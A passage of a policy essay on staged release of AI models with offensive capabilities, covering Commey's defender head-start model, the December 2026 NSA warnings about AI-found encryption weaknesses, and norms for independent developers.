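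This seems to favour immediate release, which would give both groups the model on the same day, but an advantage in access is only one of the things that matter. Release also adds more to a group that would otherwise be likely to still lack the capability after a year of restriction. With the starting values, adversaries would still lack it 39% of the time and defenders 50%, so release adds somewhat more to defenders if the model is equally useful to both. It adds most to opportunistic attackers, who would almost always still lack the capability.

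The model may also be more useful for attack than for defence. In one of Commey's examples, adversaries find substitutes four times as fast as defenders but gain five times as much from the capability. Release then adds 0.68 units of expected capability to adversaries after a year and 0.61 to defenders. Nobody can withdraw published weights if the judgement turns out to be wrong.

The argument for release is stronger when a hostile state already has an equivalent model. Withholding the model then deprives defenders of a tool without limiting that state. Controlled access can still be the better policy if release would enable enough opportunistic attackers.

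### Whether defenders finish in time

A defender-first window protects people only after the chosen defenders deploy something, such as a tested repair. Commey counts the window as a real head start if defenders deploy it before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release.

Let m be the rate at which defenders complete this work, s the adversaries' substitution rate and t the length of the window in years. At any moment x within the window, the defenders finish at a rate of m·e^(−mx), and the chance that adversaries are still without a substitute is e^(−sx). Multiplying the two and adding up over the window gives the probability of a head start:

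P = m/(m+s) × (1 − e^(−(m+s)t)).

With Commey's starting values of m = 2.5 and s = 0.95, a one-year window gives

P = 2.5/3.45 × (1 − e^(−3.45)) ≈ 0.70.

If defenders are much slower and adversaries much faster, with m = 0.5 and s = 4, the same year gives

P = 0.5/4.5 × (1 − e^(−4.5)) ≈ 0.11.

The table combines the fast and slow rates and varies the length of the window.

| Defenders' average time to deploy | Adversaries' average time to a substitute | Three-month window | One-year window | No public release |
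|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.8 months | 12.6 months | 42% | 70% | 72% |
| 4.8 months | 3 months | 31% | 38% | 38% |
| 24 months | 12.6 months | 10% | 26% | 34% |
| 24 months | 3 months | 8% | 11% | 11% |

Extending a one-year window indefinitely adds two percentage points in the top row and almost nothing when adversaries need only three months. Deploying repairs faster usually helps more. In the third row, doubling the window to two years raises the chance from 26% to 33%, while doubling the defenders' speed raises it to 44%. A laboratory that wants its delay to help defenders might therefore do better to pay for engineers who install repairs than to postpone its release further.

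The formula overstates how much a short window helps defenders. It assumes a constant rate, so defenders who haven't yet finished are as likely to finish in the first week as in any later one, whereas real organisations have to test a repair before they install it. Commey also leaves out repairs that don't work and defenders who leak the AI model. In Gans's model of liability, adversaries hurry when they see defenders making progress, but in Commey's they don't.

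P also describes a single representative deployment. If a laboratory gives 50 large companies access during its window and all of them finish early, thousands of small firms may remain exposed. Commey deals with this separately by assuming that selected defenders reach less of society than an open release would.

### How much the answer depends on the inputs

With all inputs at their starting values, Commey ranks a defender-first window of 1.72 years slightly ahead of safeguarded open weights, followed by controlled access and then minimally restricted weights. Commey warns against reading that length as advice, partly because the model capped the window at two years.

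Commey then tried 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs. Safeguarded open weights came first in 43.6% of them, the window in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimally restricted weights in 6.8%. These figures depend heavily on the ranges Commey chose for the inputs, and they are not the chances that each policy is right. Controlled access came first in 7.7% of the combinations when the ranges were narrow and in 32.3% when they were wide, almost level with safeguarded open weights at 33.4%.

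Opportunistic misuse affected the results more than the speed of sophisticated adversaries did. Controlled access did best in 2.5% of combinations when opportunistic misuse was in the lowest quarter of its range, and in 38.2% when it was in the highest. When adversaries found substitutes faster, the share for controlled access fell only from 25.3% to 12.9%. It also fell from 31.5% to 6.5% as the assumed benefits of wide access rose from the lowest quarter of their range to the highest.

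Commey calls the model's inputs illustrative, and none of them was measured. The lag between open and closed models can't substitute for s, because an adversary might steal a model long before anyone publishes an equivalent, or might download one and fail to make it work. Nobody has measured how soon defenders turn access into working protection either. The model is therefore most useful for checking an argument. Anyone who says that withholding a model gives defenders time should be able to name who would otherwise have the capability, and what defenders will have finished by the time those actors get it.

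### The encryption warnings of December 2026

On 2 December 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects the US government's most sensitive communications, announced that AI companies had privately told the government about discoveries affecting some encryption in current use. Paoletto reports in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that the agency did not say which systems were affected or exactly what the companies had found.

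The remedy was to move to post-quantum cryptography, a set of methods designed to resist quantum computers. Governments had already begun this move because engineers expect future quantum computers to break much of today's encryption. The NSA told operators of classified and military networks to speed up at once. Eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, backed the government's call. In an Associated Press story carried by WPXI, Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, said that he had received a briefing and that it was "a big deal", but that he couldn't yet give all the details.

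The government seemed to contradict itself. The NSA described a "significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information, but on the same day it said in a joint statement with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the Office of the National Cyber Director that recent advances did "not present an immediate and widespread threat". *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reported that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

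Both statements can be true, because the joint statement described the present danger to the public, while the NSA was mainly advising people who keep secrets for decades. An intelligence service can record encrypted messages now and read them once it can break the encryption. The NSA said adversaries were already collecting such material.

A rule of thumb from the cryptographer Michele Mosca shows why these operators have to act early. Let x be the number of years the information must stay secret, y the years needed to replace the encryption, and z the years until somebody can break it. There is a problem if x + y > z. Suppose records must stay secret for ten years, replacement takes five, and somebody can break the old encryption in twelve. Records sent during the last three years of the replacement will then lose their protection before their ten years are up.

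The NSA also did not declare an emergency in its technical advice. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the agency told operators to remove several methods that websites, software makers and cryptocurrencies widely use, but did not claim that anyone had broken them. The government doesn't currently approve any of those methods for its most sensitive systems. Larger versions of some older methods could serve as a stopgap.

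Two days earlier, Anthropic had published four papers on lattice cryptography, which relies on hard mathematical problems about regular grids of points in many dimensions. These papers are easy to confuse with the withheld discoveries. A US official said the NSA's warning concerned a different discovery, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal story. The NSA's guidance also left the lattice-based standards unchanged, which would be odd if they were the problem. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*, however, presented the warning as following Anthropic's disclosure.

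Anthropic's main result was a new quantum attack on the kind of problem behind two American post-quantum standards. At the key sizes in use, it is far slower than older attacks, which are already too slow to be practical. But the gap narrows as keys get larger, so enlarging them would add less security than cryptographers had thought. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a newly formed group of cryptographers, recommended continuing the move to the new standards, because a much smaller quantum computer could break today's systems.

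Anthropic staged this release, sharing the results with several of those cryptographers on 16 November and with the government before publication on 30 November. Two weeks was enough for specialists to judge the papers and have an assessment ready on the day. But rumours had spread over the preceding weekend, and holders of cryptocurrencies feared the worst. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) reports that the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi, who had seen a draft, asked why it had been left to people like him to reassure the public. A period of secrecy can itself do harm if outsiders learn that there is a secret but not how serious it is.

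### What would show that the window worked

The withheld discoveries are closer to the case Toner had in mind. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026) reports that the agencies aim to strengthen digital systems before such capabilities become widely used, including by criminals and hostile states.

Keeping the details secret during this window hinders defenders less than it usually would. An organisation can replace its encryption without knowing why the old method is in doubt, whereas a programmer can't repair a software flaw without knowing what it is. But secrecy prevents independent cryptographers from checking the officials' judgement, and foreign researchers now know that there is something to find.

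Replacing exposed systems will be slow. An executive order of June 2026 gave federal agencies until 2030 to change how their most important systems exchange keys, until 2031 for digital signatures and until 2035 to finish everything, according to Matishak and Martin. Suppose replacement takes five years on average, and outsiders take two years to rediscover the weakness. If nobody publishes it deliberately, Commey's formula gives 0.2/(0.2 + 0.5), so about 29% of systems would be replaced before the weakness is rediscovered. If replacement took half as long, the figure would be 44%. Both rates are invented, but they show how easily a weakness kept secret for two years could still leave most systems exposed.

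Judging the real window would require knowing when the companies made their disclosures, when an outsider first found the same weakness, and how many exposed systems had changed their encryption by then. The last figure may exist, because the NSA told operators to list their encryption methods and report vulnerable systems, according to MeriTalk. Those reports will cover government networks but not small businesses, and officials may keep them secret.

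How quickly an organisation can change encryption algorithms is another useful measure of its readiness. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, treats it as a better measure than confidence in any particular algorithm. An organisation that can replace an algorithm in a month is better prepared for both this discovery and the next.

A few years without known attacks would be weak evidence that delay had worked, since a spy agency that had learned to read other people's messages would not announce it. The secret could also leak from the companies that hold it. In CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*, Philip Reiner of the non-profit Institute for Security and Technology urged AI companies to guard their models as national security assets.

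Software flaws should be easier to track, because each repair has a date. In July 2026 the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that checks flaws found with the help of AI and passes them to those who can fix them. Commey notes that the announcement gave no figures for how long repairs took or how much harm they prevented. Without those figures, nobody can tell whether early access has protected anyone outside the group that received it.

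### Which attackers a norm delays

A norm among independent developers does little to slow a well-funded state, which can train its own models or copy someone else's. In September 2026 the NSA and two other agencies warned that companies based in China were distilling American models on an industrial scale. The norm matters more for people who would never build or copy a model but would use one that a stranger had made easy to use.

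An attacker needs intercepted messages, and perhaps a great deal of computing power, to profit from a weakness in encryption, so the most worrying attackers are the least likely to wait for an amateur to publish one. Fraud and simple extortion require much less, and a free tool can bring in thousands of new attackers. Binding independent developers to staged release is therefore likely to prevent more harm from easy-to-use tools than from findings that are hard to exploit, although many honest users also want those tools.

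Independent publication can still undo a delay that was helping defenders. In Commey's formula, it gives attackers another way to get the capability, so its rate is added to s. In the earlier example, each of 100 developers had a 1% chance of publishing in any month, which comes to about 12 publications a year. The table shows the chance of a head start in a one-year window when all 100 developers might publish, when a campaign has persuaded 80 of them not to, and when none will.

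| | 100 might publish | 20 might publish | None would publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast defenders, slow adversaries (m = 2.5, s = 0.95) | 16% | 43% | 70% |
| Slow defenders, fast adversaries (m = 0.5, s = 4) | 3% | 7% | 11% |

Persuading the 80 adds 27 percentage points in the first case and 4 in the second. Restraint by independent developers helps most when defenders are quick and the other routes are slow. When defenders are slow and a rival's model is a few months away, even full compliance achieves little, and fines or account closures to enforce it would be hard to justify.

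Independent developers can also remove protections from models that are already public. Commey assumes that sophisticated adversaries can remove a model's default safeguards, but that the safeguards still prevent 62% of opportunistic misuse because casual users don't bother to remove them. Commey's analysis doesn't include anyone who removes the safeguards once and publishes the result. Thousands of such modified models exist, so the real figure may be much lower, and releasing open weights with safeguards may be less attractive than Commey's results suggest. A norm against publishing these versions would restrict developers less than a norm against publishing at all, and it would be aimed at opportunistic attackers, whom restraint can most plausibly delay.

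Many independent developers are defenders. A volunteer who maintains a widely used encryption library may protect more people than a large company's security department, but has no sales contact at a laboratory and may not qualify for early access. If such people have to wait, the restriction slows the defence it was meant to help. Giving them early access under confidentiality terms would speed up repairs. It would also give some independents a reason to follow the norm, since they would lose that access if they broke it.
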